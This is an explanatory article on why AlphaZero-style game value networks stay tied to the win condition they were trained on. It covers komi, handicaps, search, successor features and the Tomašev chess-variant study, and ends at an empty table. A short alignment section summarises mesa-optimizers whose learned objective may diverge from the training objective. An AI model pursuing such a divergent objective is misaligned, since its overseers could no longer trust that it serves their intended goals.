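# Retraining game-playing value networks for altered rules and win conditions

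## How AlphaZero-style programs work, and what komi, scoring rules and handicaps are

AlphaZero is a program for two-player board games that the London company DeepMind introduced in 2017. It was given only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and it learned each game by playing millions of games against itself, starting with random moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it then beat a world-champion program in each game. Later programs such as Leela Chess Zero (chess) and KataGo (Go) follow the same design.

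An AlphaZero-style program is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. One part of it, the value network, takes in a position and predicts who will win. Training fits that prediction to one set of rules, but the rules can change. A chess organiser might count stalemate as a win, a Go association might alter the points White gets for moving second, and a strong player might give a weaker one a head start. Much of what the program has learned, such as how to capture stones or trap a king, should still apply after a small rule change. It is less clear whether the prediction of the winner can be separated from the rest, so that people could change the program's goal after training without making it learn the game again.

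### Policy and value

Given a position s, AlphaZero's network returns a pair (p, v). The policy output p gives each move a probability of being good; the program sets illegal moves to zero and rescales the others. The value output v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the average result z for the player to move, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If that player would win 70% of games from the position, draw 10% and lose 20%, v should be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Half wins and half draws would also give 0.5, so the share of draws cannot be worked out from v alone, which matters if a new rule changes what a draw is worth.

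The two outputs share most of their network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) compared this arrangement with two separate networks in AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero. Sharing made the move predictions slightly less accurate but the program much stronger. It also means that retraining the value output later changes layers that the policy output uses, unless those layers are frozen.

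### One simulation of the search

The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) before each move instead of simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. The search grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and it provides much of the program's strength. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 using the network alone. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means scoring about three points in four games.

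For each move a from a position s, the tree stores four numbers. N(s, a) counts the simulations that have gone through the move, W(s, a) adds up the values they brought back, Q(s, a) is the average, W divided by N, and P(s, a) is the move's probability from the policy output. One simulation runs like this:

1. Select. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), then does the same in the next position, until it comes to one that it has not yet evaluated.
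2. Expand and evaluate. It runs the network once on the new position. The policy output supplies P for every legal move there, with N, W and Q starting at zero, and the value output supplies v. If the game has ended, the program applies the rules and uses the true result in place of v.
3. Back up. It returns along the path, adds one to N for each move, adds v to W and recomputes Q. The sign of v flips at every other step, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

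The term U comes from a rule with the name PUCT:

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s) is the sum of N(s, b) over all moves b from the position, and c sets how much the search explores. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) set c to 1.1 for KataGo. In the original AlphaZero, c rises slowly as the search goes on, according to *AlphaViT* (2024), a study of one network for several games and board sizes.

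Suppose c is 1 and a position has two legal moves. Move A has P = 0.6, eight visits and Q = 0.10. Move B has P = 0.3, one visit and Q = 0.05. With nine total visits, √N(s) is 3, so A scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.30 and B scores 0.05 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.50. The program tries B, although A has the higher Q so far. If the simulation returns −0.35, B's average falls to −0.15 and its score to about 0.17, so the program tries A next. Policy and visit counts have the most influence early in the search, and the values matter more as visits accumulate.

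AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training. In matches it then played the move with the most visits.

### The self-play loop

Training begins with random weights. The program plays both sides of a game, with a search before every move, and picks moves in proportion to their visit counts so that the games vary. At the end the rules give the result. For every position of the game the program stores the position itself, the search's visit counts as a list of proportions π, and the result z from the viewpoint of the player to move. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

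(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls the value output towards the final result. For example, if v was 0.2 and the player won, the error is 0.8² = 0.64. The sum over moves pulls the policy output towards the visit counts, which usually favour better moves than the original policy output did. The last term, where θ is the weights and k is a small constant, keeps the weights from growing too large. New games use the updated network, so better predictions improve the search, which in turn improves the training data.

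The value output has much less to learn from than the policy output. The search for each move gives the policy output a full list of proportions, whereas Wu points out that a whole game gives the value output only one noisy result.

This training takes a lot of computation. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) reports that AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The team trained a separate network from scratch for each game.

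### Where the rules enter

In this process, the rules determine the legal moves, the score of any finished position that a simulation reaches inside the tree, and the result labels that the value output learns from.

Ordinary program code determines which moves are legal and how finished positions are scored. A programmer can edit that code after training, and the next search will follow the new version. But the edit doesn't change the network's weights, which were trained on the results of games played under the old win condition. Early in a game of chess or Go, hardly any simulation reaches a finished position, so nearly every value the search averages is a prediction learned from those old games.

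Different rule changes affect different parts of the program. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained the program on nine altered versions of chess. Banning castling removes legal moves but doesn't change the rules for checkmate or draws. Counting stalemate as a win changes only the scoring and the training labels.

The chess network's inputs also presuppose particular rules, since they include castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves without progress. Some training labels reflect convenience as much as the rules of the game, because Silver and colleagues cut off very long training games, calling them draws in chess and shogi and scoring the board as it stood in Go.

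*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, runs its search inside a learned model of the game. This leaves a programmer less rule code to edit than with AlphaZero.

### How a game of Go ends, and komi

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Black moves first. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who fills the last empty point next to a connected group of the opponent's stones captures the group and removes it from the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row normally end the game. The player with the higher score wins, and a win by half a point counts the same as a win by a hundred.

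There are two common ways to count. Area scoring, the Chinese method, gives a player one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point they surround. Territory scoring, the Japanese method, counts the surrounded empty points and subtracts the stones that the player has lost to capture. Here is a finished game in which each side placed 110 stones:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
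| Stones on the board | 105 | 100 |
| Empty points surrounded | 80 | 76 |
| Stones lost to capture | 5 | 10 |
| Area score | 185 | 176 |
| Territory score | 75 | 66 |

Black leads by nine either way. The British Go Association's *American Go Association Rules* proves that the two margins agree whenever both players have placed equally many stones, because a surplus of stones on the board then equals the difference in captures. The margins can differ, usually by no more than a point, if one side passes early or Black makes both the first and the last move. Handicap stones can also make them differ, according to the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules*.

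Moving first is an advantage, and komi makes up for it. *The game of Go*, John Tromp's page on the Tromp-Taylor rules (a short, exact form of area scoring), defines it as a fixed amount that the players agree to add to White's final score. The usual figures are 6.5 in Japan and Korea and 7.5 in China, and the half point rules out ties. In the game above, where Black's score margin before komi is 9:

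- With a komi of 7.5, 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, and Black wins by a point and a half.
- With a komi of 9.5, 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, and White wins by half a point.

The stones are the same in both lines, but the winner is different. The Japanese Go association made a real change of this kind in 2002, when it raised its komi from 5.5 to 6.5 after finding that Black was winning nearly 52% of games.

The board position doesn't show the komi, the extra points given to one side. Silver and colleagues therefore gave AlphaGo Zero an input for the colour to play, so that the network could take into account which side receives them. It has no input for the size of the komi, so its values can only reflect the komi used in its training games. KataGo does take komi as an input. A change of scoring method can matter much less. AlphaGo Zero trained under Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a definite result even for an unfinished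 board, and played its matches under Chinese rules, but both count area.

### Handicap stones and piece odds

When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before White's first move. Black usually gets one stone per rank of difference, from two up to nine. Komi is then reduced to half a point, only to break ties.

Under area counting, each extra black stone is itself worth a point. The US Go Congress' *Rules and Guidelines* correct for this by giving White one more point for every black stone after the first, so a nine-stone game has a komi of 0.5 under territory scoring and 8.5 under area scoring. A Go handicap therefore changes the komi as well as the starting position.

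In chess, the stronger player can give odds by starting without a piece, such as a knight (knight odds) or the queen (queen odds). This changes only the starting position, since the remaining pieces move as usual and checkmate still wins. Tomašev and colleagues deliberately excluded such changes, keeping the number and arrangement of pieces fixed in all nine of their variants.

Handicaps are a problem for a value network trained by self-play because it learns from games between equally strong players. In a nine-stone game, its value output for White should therefore be close to −1 from the first move, which is a reasonable forecast against an equal opponent but a poor one against a beginner.

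### Elo ratings

Most of the evidence about these programs comes as differences in Elo. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E = 1/1.316, or 76%. Silver and colleagues round this to 75%. (The formula as they print it has e where the 10 should be, which would give only 62%.)

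A match score can also be converted into an Elo difference. In the 1,000-game chess match of the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues report 155 wins for AlphaZero over the chess program Stockfish, 6 losses and, by subtraction, 839 draws. That is a score of 57.5%, or a lead of about 52 Elo points, which looks small for a match with 25 times as many wins as losses. Draws pull the score toward 50% and so shrink the Elo difference, which means that the same Elo gap in chess and in Go does not represent the same achievement.

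A rating also requires opponents, and the new chess variants had no established programs to play against, so Tomašev and colleagues could not formally assess how strong their networks were. They relied in part on the judgement of a co-author, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

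## Why a value network is tied to one win condition

A value network predicts the average result of the games that could follow from a position. That average depends on how likely each game is and on how the rules score it. From Black's viewpoint, the value of a position s is

v(s) = Σ P(f | s, M, π_B, π_W) × r(f)

The sum runs over every finished game f that could follow from s. P is the probability of that game, given the move rules M and the policies π_B and π_W by which Black and White choose their moves. The win condition r gives each finished game a result of +1, 0 or −1. Self-play supplies positions and results rather than these separate parts, and the weights come to store only the sum.

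In AlphaZero, both policies are the program itself, including its search, at the strength it had when it played the training games. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* that the first AlphaGo's value network instead learned from games that a policy network played against itself, with search added only for match play. (Neither Wu is the developer of KataGo.) The ideal target is the value under perfect play, but the value under one self-play policy is used in its place.

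Under perfect play, a position's value would no longer depend on who is playing, but it would still depend on the rules. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) report in *SAI*, a paper on a Go program of that name, that their networks for a 7 × 7 board put the fair komi at 9 points. If that figure is right, the empty board is worth +1 to Black under perfect play at a komi of 8.5 and −1 at 9.5.

### Result rules, move rules and handicaps

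Rule changes differ in which part of the formula they alter.

| Change | Example | What it alters | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result rules | A new komi, or stalemate counted as a win | r | Legal moves |
| Move rules | Pawns that can move sideways | M, and so P | Scoring of finished games |
| Starting position or opponent | Knight odds against a weaker player | s and one of the policies | r and M |

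If only the rule for deciding the winner changed, two players who carried on as before would play the same games with the same probabilities, but some of those games would have a different result. For example, counting stalemate as a win turns some drawn chess games into wins. A value of 0.5 doesn't show how many of the draws behind it were stalemates, so a programmer can't correct it by hand.

A new move rule changes which games are possible. If pawns could move sideways, a blocked pawn could step around the piece in front of it, and some drawn endgames would become wins even though the definition of checkmate stays the same. Rescoring the old games wouldn't help, because people and programs would play differently under the new rule.

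A handicap breaks the assumption of two equal players under which the network was trained, and in Go it usually changes the komi too. The starting position is also rare in the training data. In chess, for example, self-play from the normal start almost never produces a full board with one knight missing.

Wu and colleagues show how much the assumed strength of the players matters. They collected 10,000 games played on the KGS Go server at a komi of 0.5, which is usual when White is slightly stronger. Their network could output a win rate for each of many komi values, and at 0.5 it gave Black 63% on the empty board. That is reasonable for equal players, but Black won only 39.88% of the games. A network trained only at 7.5 starts from about 50%, so it was closer to the actual result by accident. After about 150 moves, the output for the correct komi had the smaller error. By then the position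 already reflected much of the difference in skill, and the scoring rule mattered more.

### How one point of komi reverses the best move

Suppose Black can choose between two moves near the end of a Go game. Move A always leads to a score margin of 7. Move B leads to a margin of 13 with probability 0.4 and a margin of 3 otherwise. Black wins if the margin is greater than the komi.

| Komi | Black's win chance after A | Black's win chance after B | Better move |
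|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0 | 0.4 | B |
| 6.5 | 1 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Equal |

Move A loses by half a point at 7.5 komi, so Black has to gamble on B, but at 6.5 komi A wins by half a point and gambling is a mistake. A program playing Black and relying only on a network trained at 7.5 will still choose B at 6.5, giving up a certain win for a 40% chance of one. Wu and colleagues note that programs commonly used networks trained at 7.5 in 6.5-komi games because training another set was expensive.

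This usually does no harm. In Wu and colleagues' sample of 10,000 games at a komi of 6.5, only 0.78% ended with Black ahead by exactly the half point that a komi of 7.5 would have reversed. For games at a komi of 0.5, the share with a result that 7.5 would have changed was 5.33%, because the gap in komi is larger. Such cases are rare but can occur in important games. They give the example of DeepZenGo, a program that lost this way to Mi Yuting, a leading professional, in the World Go Championship.

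One of DeepZenGo's developers proposed a workaround. Programs of that period averaged the value network's prediction with the results of rollouts, which are fast, rough games played out to the end. The rollouts used ordinary scoring code, so a programmer could set their komi to 5.5, one point too low, to offset a network trained with komi one point too high. In the example, if both sources were exact and had equal weight, A would get (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and B would get (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. The program would correctly choose A, although it would still estimate a certain win at 50%. This workaround can't be used with AlphaZero, which has no rollouts.

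The win rate also can't rank moves when all of them are certain to win, as in the last row of the table, where komi is 0.5, or when all of them are certain to lose. In the search rule from the previous section, a move's score is Q + U. If Q is the same for all moves, only U separates them. The visits then end up roughly in proportion to the policy output's probabilities, so the search changes the initial preferences very little.

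This indifference is harmless for a player who only wants to win against a perfect opponent. But real opponents make mistakes, so a program that is far behind needs to choose moves that keep the game close enough for a mistake to matter. Morandin and colleagues trace the weak endgame moves in AlphaGo's published games to the same cause. They compare this indifference to the vanishing gradient problem, where a curve becomes so flat that training gets no signal from it.

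### Why a distribution over margins is more useful than a win rate

No formula can convert a win rate at 7.5 komi into one at 6.5 komi using the win rate alone. For example, another move, C, might lead to a margin of 13 with probability 0.4 and a margin of 7 otherwise. At a komi of 7.5, B and C both have a win chance of 0.4, so a perfect value network would give them the same number. At 6.5, B still wins 40% of the time, but C always wins. A formula given only the number 0.4 would have to return the same answer for both.

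Predicting the average margin doesn't solve this either. Moves A and B both have an average margin of 7 (for B, 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 3 = 7), but their win chances differ at both 6.5 and 7.5.

The full distribution over margins does contain the answer, because for any komi k

P(Black wins at komi k) = P(margin > k)

A network that predicts the probability of each score margin can therefore give a win rate for a komi of 7.5, 6.5 or 0.5 without further training. Some Go networks instead output a win rate for each of many komi values, which is equivalent. KataGo predicts the score as well as the winner.

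This conversion is limited because the probabilities come from games in which both players were trying to win at the old komi. When Black has to choose between A and B, a player trained at a komi of 7.5 will choose B, so the network learns that the position before the choice leads to a margin of 13 with probability 0.4 and 3 otherwise. Converting to a komi of 6.5 gives P(margin > 6.5) = 0.4, but the correct value is 1, because a player who knew the komi was 6.5 would choose A and win every time.

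The converted figure can be too high or too low, because both players adapt to the new komi. If only Black adapted, the figure could be too low but never too high, since Black could always keep playing the old way. The error should be small when little of the game remains or when the komi changes only slightly. If the komi changes a lot and the game is still in the opening, the players would aim for different kinds of game, because a player who needs to win by 20 points takes risks that a player who needs one point avoids.

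Morandin and colleagues similarly criticize Wu and colleagues for training a network to learn 41 win rates from the final margin of a single game, which they call "not a robust approach". In their own training, Morandin and colleagues sometimes restart a game from the middle with a komi chosen to make the position even, so that the program also plays from there to win under the new komi.

### Successor features and universal value functions

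Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward, have studied the same problem in a more general form. They call the goal a reward function and call the rule for what happens after each action the dynamics. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) asked in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* how a program could reuse what it had learned when the reward function changes but the dynamics stay the same.

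They start by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w. The features φ describe what happened and the weights w give how much each feature is worth. The value of action a under a fixed policy π then splits into two parts:

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The successor features ψ^π are the expected totals of each feature if the program takes action a and then follows π. Later features count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which the Go example below omits. To change the goal, a programmer replaces w and keeps ψ^π.

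The margin distribution is an example of this. Suppose each possible margin has a feature that equals 1 if the game ends with that margin and 0 otherwise. Then ψ^π is the list of margin probabilities, and w lists the result for each margin. At a komi of 7.5, the weights for margins of 3, 7 and 13 are −1, −1 and +1. At 6.5, the weight for a margin of 7 becomes +1. The value of A rises from −1 to +1, while the value of B stays at 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2.

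A program that recomputes both values in this way will now choose A, even though π would have chosen B. Barreto and colleagues extend the idea to several stored policies. The program evaluates each action for every policy under the new weights, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one, apart from approximation errors. But ψ^π for earlier positions is still based on π choosing B later, so the program may avoid a line of play that has become a certain win.

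They also prove a limit on how far this method can fall short of the best policy for the new reward. With exact predictions, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × φ_max × ‖w_new − w_old‖

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list and w_old belongs to the most similar task already learned. The guarantee is strong when the tasks are close together. For the change from 7.5 to 6.5, φ_max is 1 and one weight moves from −1 to +1, a distance of 2. The limit is then at least 4, whereas no two results in the game differ by more than 2. The theorem therefore promises nothing about even a one-point change of komi, at least with features defined this way.

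Their experiments gave good results in settings without an opponent. In one, a program collected objects in a four-room maze while the rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such tasks, its average return was more than double that of another method that also reused old policies. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target locations and improved on the other 8 as well. A board game is harder because the opponent's replies are part of the dynamics. An opponent who knows the new komi will reply differently, which breaks the assumption that only the reward has changed. A new move rule also breaks this assumption because it changes the dynamics directly.

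*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) instead gives the network the goal g as an input, so that it computes V(s, g). The training target is the value of the best policy for each goal, which avoids the dependence on one old policy but loses the clean separation between reward and dynamics. The network has to learn from examples how the value changes with the goal, and it has to generalise to goals outside those examples.

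Schaul and colleagues tested this in small grid mazes. A network trained on a random half of the possible goals gave useful values for the other half. They then trained a network on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and it could also direct a program to goals in the fourth. The network succeeded in this harder test partly because the goals were themselves locations in the maze, it described goals and locations with the same features, and its training had already included the fourth room's locations as starting points. A Go or chess network can't transfer knowledge in this way because komi and stalemate rules aren't positions on the board. KataGo follows the universal approach by taking komi as an input and training on games with a range of komi values.

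### When search repairs a wrong value

Even with an outdated value network, a program's search uses the edited rule code whenever it reaches a finished game. If both A and B end the game within a few moves, a search with the komi set to 6.5 will find the true results and choose A. The search can correct for the network only if it reaches enough finished games to outweigh the old predictions.

Because Q is an average, a few finished games may not be enough to correct it. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a move that loses under the new rules. Ninety returned the network's old prediction of +0.8, and ten reached a finished game worth −1. Then Q = (90 × 0.8 − 10)/100 = 0.62, so the move still looks good.

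Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, measured how well search corrects mistakes in chess endgames with three or four pieces. They checked Leela Chess Zero's moves against endgame tablebases, which are databases of perfect play, and counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. For king and queen against king and rook, their strong network made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions using the policy output alone, and 46 with 400 simulations per move. The remaining mistakes were all in positions far from the end of the game.

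In one position, a pawn move won and a king move only drew, but the value output was higher for the king move (0.146) than for the pawn move (0.105). The program chose the king move in searches of up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200, the search tree became deep enough to confirm the win, and the pawn move's Q value rose sharply. The program played the pawn move from 2,700 simulations on. Another position needed about 12,000 simulations.

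These networks played under the rules they had trained on, so the results are an optimistic guide to play after a rule change. Haque and colleagues found that search can also correct a bad value without reaching the end of the game, if the network judges later positions more accurately than the first one. This works when errors are scattered. After the win condition changes, the later positions carry the same error because the network learned them all under the old rule, and averaging them won't remove it. Search then has to reach the end of the game, which it can do in a four-piece endgame but not during most of a game of Go.

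### The same question in AI alignment

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Researchers in this field want to know whether they could change a trained system's goal while keeping its abilities. Adapting a game program to a new win condition requires this kind of change.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective used to train a system from any objective the system itself pursues. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer, whose objective might match the training objective only on the training data. The inner alignment problem is the problem of making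 the two objectives match.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that Go and chess programs are an easier case because programmers wrote the search and only the heuristics, or rules of thumb, come from training. They suggest that combining a hand-written search with a network trained to predict the objective could prevent some kinds of misalignment, but they warn that the training data doesn't determine what such a network will predict in unfamiliar conditions. For example, when the komi changes, the programmer knows where the goal enters the search code and can quickly edit it, but the value network that guides the search still estimates the chance of winning under the old komi.

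*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network that learned by itself to search for solutions to Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and identifies both its planning process and its learned value function. The network's preference for shorter paths is implicit in how the planning process works, so replacing only the value function might leave part of the old goal in place.

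John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes changing such a goal directly. Researchers would use interpretability tools, which reveal what a network computes, to find the network's learned search process and its concept of the goal people want, then connect the two. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, though people would still have to choose the right goal. The proposal assumes that the network contains a search process that can take a new target, and that it represents the wanted goal in a form people can find.

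One commenter on Wentworth's post objected that the chess engine Stockfish combines a search, which could serve any goal, with specialised heuristics that only help it win. If the goal were instead to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, the heuristics and endgame tables would be useless, and finding replacements would probably take "an entirely parallel learning process". Wentworth had answered a similar objection by arguing that many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps to find a path between any two points in a maze.

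A Go network's predictions of which stones will survive are useful at any komi, as long as the players' aims don't change much, but its prediction of the winner can be wrong after komi changes by a single point.

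## Training a new network from scratch for each rule set

The simplest way to replace an outdated value network is to train another from scratch under the new rules. The new network starts from random weights, so it keeps no predictions from the old game, and every result it learns from follows the new win condition. Tomašev and colleagues did this for nine altered versions of chess and compared the networks with one they had trained on the ordinary game. The comparison shows how much a rule change alters good play, but they didn't test how well the ordinary chess network would play under the new rules.

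### Nine altered versions of chess

Top chess professionals draw many of their games and memorise long opening sequences, which has led to many proposals for new rules. People would normally have to play a new version for years to find out what it is like. Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero to find out sooner. They kept the board and the starting position, and changed one main rule at a time.

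| Variant | Rule change |
|---|---|
| No-castling | Players can't castle (move the king and a rook together, usually to get the king to safety) |
| No-castling (10) | Players can't castle in their first ten moves |
| Pawn one square | Pawns lose their initial two-square move |
| Stalemate=win | A player who forces stalemate wins |
| Torpedo | Pawns can move one or two squares forward from anywhere |
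| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also move two squares from the rank after their starting one |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can move one square backwards, as far as their starting rank |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can move one square sideways |
| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces |

In ordinary chess, the game is a draw by stalemate if the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check. Of the nine variants, only Stalemate=win changes the win condition without changing how the pieces move. Pawn-back and Pawn-sideways make small changes to both. Chess normally allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The new pawn moves don't restart this count, because players could otherwise delay the draw forever by moving pawns back and forth.

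All ten networks used the same training settings. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the 2022 journal version of the study, confirms that each one started from random weights. Each network trained for 1 million steps of 4,096 positions, and the program ran 800 simulations per move in self-play. It added random noise to the policy output and varied its moves according to visit counts only for the first 30 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). Training used each self-play position 0.12 times on average, which implies about 34 billion positions for each network.

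Each finished network then played 10,000 games against itself at about one second per move and 1,000 more at about one minute per move. AlphaZero plays nearly the same game every time under fixed conditions, so Tomašev and colleagues again randomised the opening, this time for the first 20 half-moves.

### Draw rates and White's score

White's score in this table counts a draw as half a win.

| Variant | Draws, 1 second | Draws, 1 minute | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute |
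|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (ordinary chess) | 88.2% | 97.9% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No-castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| No-castling (10) | 90.0% | 98.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawn one square | 88.9% | 98.8% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Stalemate=win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Torpedo | 71.9% | 89.4% | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Semi-torpedo | 81.0% | 96.4% | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| Pawn-back | 91.6% | 99.0% | 51.1% | 50.1% |
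| Pawn-sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Self-capture | 87.8% | 98.1% | 52.6% | 50.8% |

Changing the win condition had a small effect. At one second per move, Stalemate=win had 214 fewer draws than Classical in 10,000 games. White won 1,000 games instead of 772, while Black won 394 instead of 409, so the side with the first-move advantage got all of the benefit. At one minute per move, the difference was 8 draws in 1,000. (*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* gives the reduction at one second as 2.4%, which is relative to the classical number of draws. In percentage points it is 2.1.)

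Torpedo, which changes how pawns move, had 1,629 fewer draws than Classical at one second per move. White scored 56.8% in Torpedo, which corresponds to an advantage of about 48 Elo points, compared with 21 in Stalemate=win and 13 in Classical.

Vladimir Kramnik, who studied the games for the paper, had expected stalemate to matter more. The new rule does change some basic endgames. A king and pawn against a lone king is often a draw in ordinary chess because the defender can reach stalemate, and some of these positions are now wins. A king and two knights can also beat a lone king by stalemating it. But Kramnik found that the defender could usually avoid such endgames earlier in the game.

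Stalemate ended 37.2% of the decisive one-second games, or about 519. This is more than twice the number of extra decisive games, because the program often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate instead. Both now count as +1, so the value output doesn't favor either. In one published game, the program had an easy win by move 55 but didn't give checkmate until move 112.

In Torpedo, 94% of games included at least one of the new two-square pawn moves. Kramnik noted that the threat of these moves also affected games with few of them, because both players arranged their pawns to discourage them. A new move can therefore change the value of a position even if nobody plays it.

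Tomašev and colleagues used the results of their test games to calculate the probability that each variant's true draw rate was below that of classical chess. For Torpedo, it was about 100% at both one second and one minute per move. For Stalemate=win, it was about 100% at one second and 87% at one minute. The calculation accounts for chance in the test games but not in training. They compared only one network per rule set, and a second classical network might have drawn slightly more or fewer games than the first.

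Thinking time affected White's score more than the stalemate rule did. In self-play at the end of training, White scored 54.1% in Classical and 54.9% in Stalemate=win. On the value network's scale from −1 to +1, these scores average about 0.08 and 0.10. At one minute per move, both averages were close to 0.02. The training games had extra randomness as well as shorter searches, so thinking time may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop illustrates how values depend on the strength of play as well as on the rules.

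### How the piece values changed

Chess players compare trades by giving each piece a value in pawns, traditionally 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Tomašev and colleagues estimated these values for every variant from the one-second games. They did not read them from the value network. Instead, they fitted a much simpler function that predicts the result from piece counts alone:

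g(s) = tanh(w₀ + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q)

Here d_P is the number of pawns the player to move has minus the number the opponent has, and the other differences cover knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. The fitting procedure chose the weights w that minimised the squared error between g and the final result. Dividing each piece's weight by w_P gave its value in pawns.

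| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate=win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The classical estimates are close to the traditional values, which suggests that the method works reasonably well. In Torpedo and Pawn-sideways, every other piece is worth fewer pawns because pawns are stronger. By these figures, giving up a rook for four pawns is a bad trade in classical chess, where a rook is worth 5.63 pawns, but a slightly good one in Torpedo, where it is worth 3.58. A network that evaluated Torpedo positions by classical piece values would misjudge such trades from early in the game.

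Stalemate=win also lowers the other piece values, most clearly the rook's, possibly because an extra pawn is worth more when stalemate no longer saves the defender. The difference could also be partly noise, since the paper gives no margins of error. Tomašev and colleagues describe the values in this variant as similar to the classical ones.

### How the openings changed

Tomašev and colleagues compared the openings of different variants by their policy outputs, without any search, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

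D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

The sum runs over opening sequences s, where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two networks' policy outputs assign to s. D is zero if the networks agree completely. It is infinite if p includes a move that is illegal under q's rules, so they always used the variant with fewer legal moves as p. They estimated each figure from 10,000 sampled sequences.

From Classical to Stalemate=win, D was 2.59, so a typical classical opening was about 13 times less likely under the Stalemate=win policy (e^2.59 ≈ 13). D was 11.89 for Torpedo, a factor of about 146,000, and 24.23 for Pawn-sideways. These factors are so large because small differences at each move multiply over a whole opening. Self-capture, at 5.24, was closer to Classical than Torpedo or Pawn-sideways because its new moves are rarely useful. The study has no figure for two separately trained classical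 networks, which would probably also differ somewhat, so some of the 2.59 may have nothing to do with stalemate.

For White's first move, the classical policy gave a 38% probability to moving the queen's pawn two squares, while the Torpedo policy gave it 66%. The Pawn one square policy gave four quiet one-square pawn moves a combined probability of 60%, compared with 13% under the classical policy. The classical network strongly preferred to answer a two-square move of White's king's pawn with the Berlin Defence, in which White's main reply is to castle. Banning castling removed this defence, and the network trained without castling spread Black's probability over more lines.

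Tomašev and colleagues also estimated how many extra moves a classical player would have to consider in each variant. For every move, they took the larger of the probabilities given by the classical and variant networks, then rescaled these values to add up to 1. From these they calculated an effective number of moves (the exponential of the entropy, which equals n if n moves are equally likely) and subtracted the effective number for the classical network alone.

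Suppose the classical policy gives 0.5 each to moves A and B, and the variant's policy gives 0.5 each to B and C. Taking the larger of the two probabilities for each move gives 0.5 for all three, which rescales to one third each. The combined player therefore considers three moves, one more than the classical player did.

For Stalemate=win this number started at about zero and rose slowly during the opening, perhaps because the endgames the players were heading for now had different values. For the first move of Torpedo it was −1.8, since the classical player already considered the one move that the Torpedo policy strongly favoured. This comparison is the study's closest test of the classical network on new rules, but it covers only the choice of opening moves, and a player that considers all the right moves could still misjudge the resulting positions.

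Tomašev and colleagues had the networks play 1,000 one-second games from each of four openings that experts consider slightly inferior for one side, to see how the value of those positions changed.

| Opening and result | Classical | Stalemate=win | Torpedo | Pawn-sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
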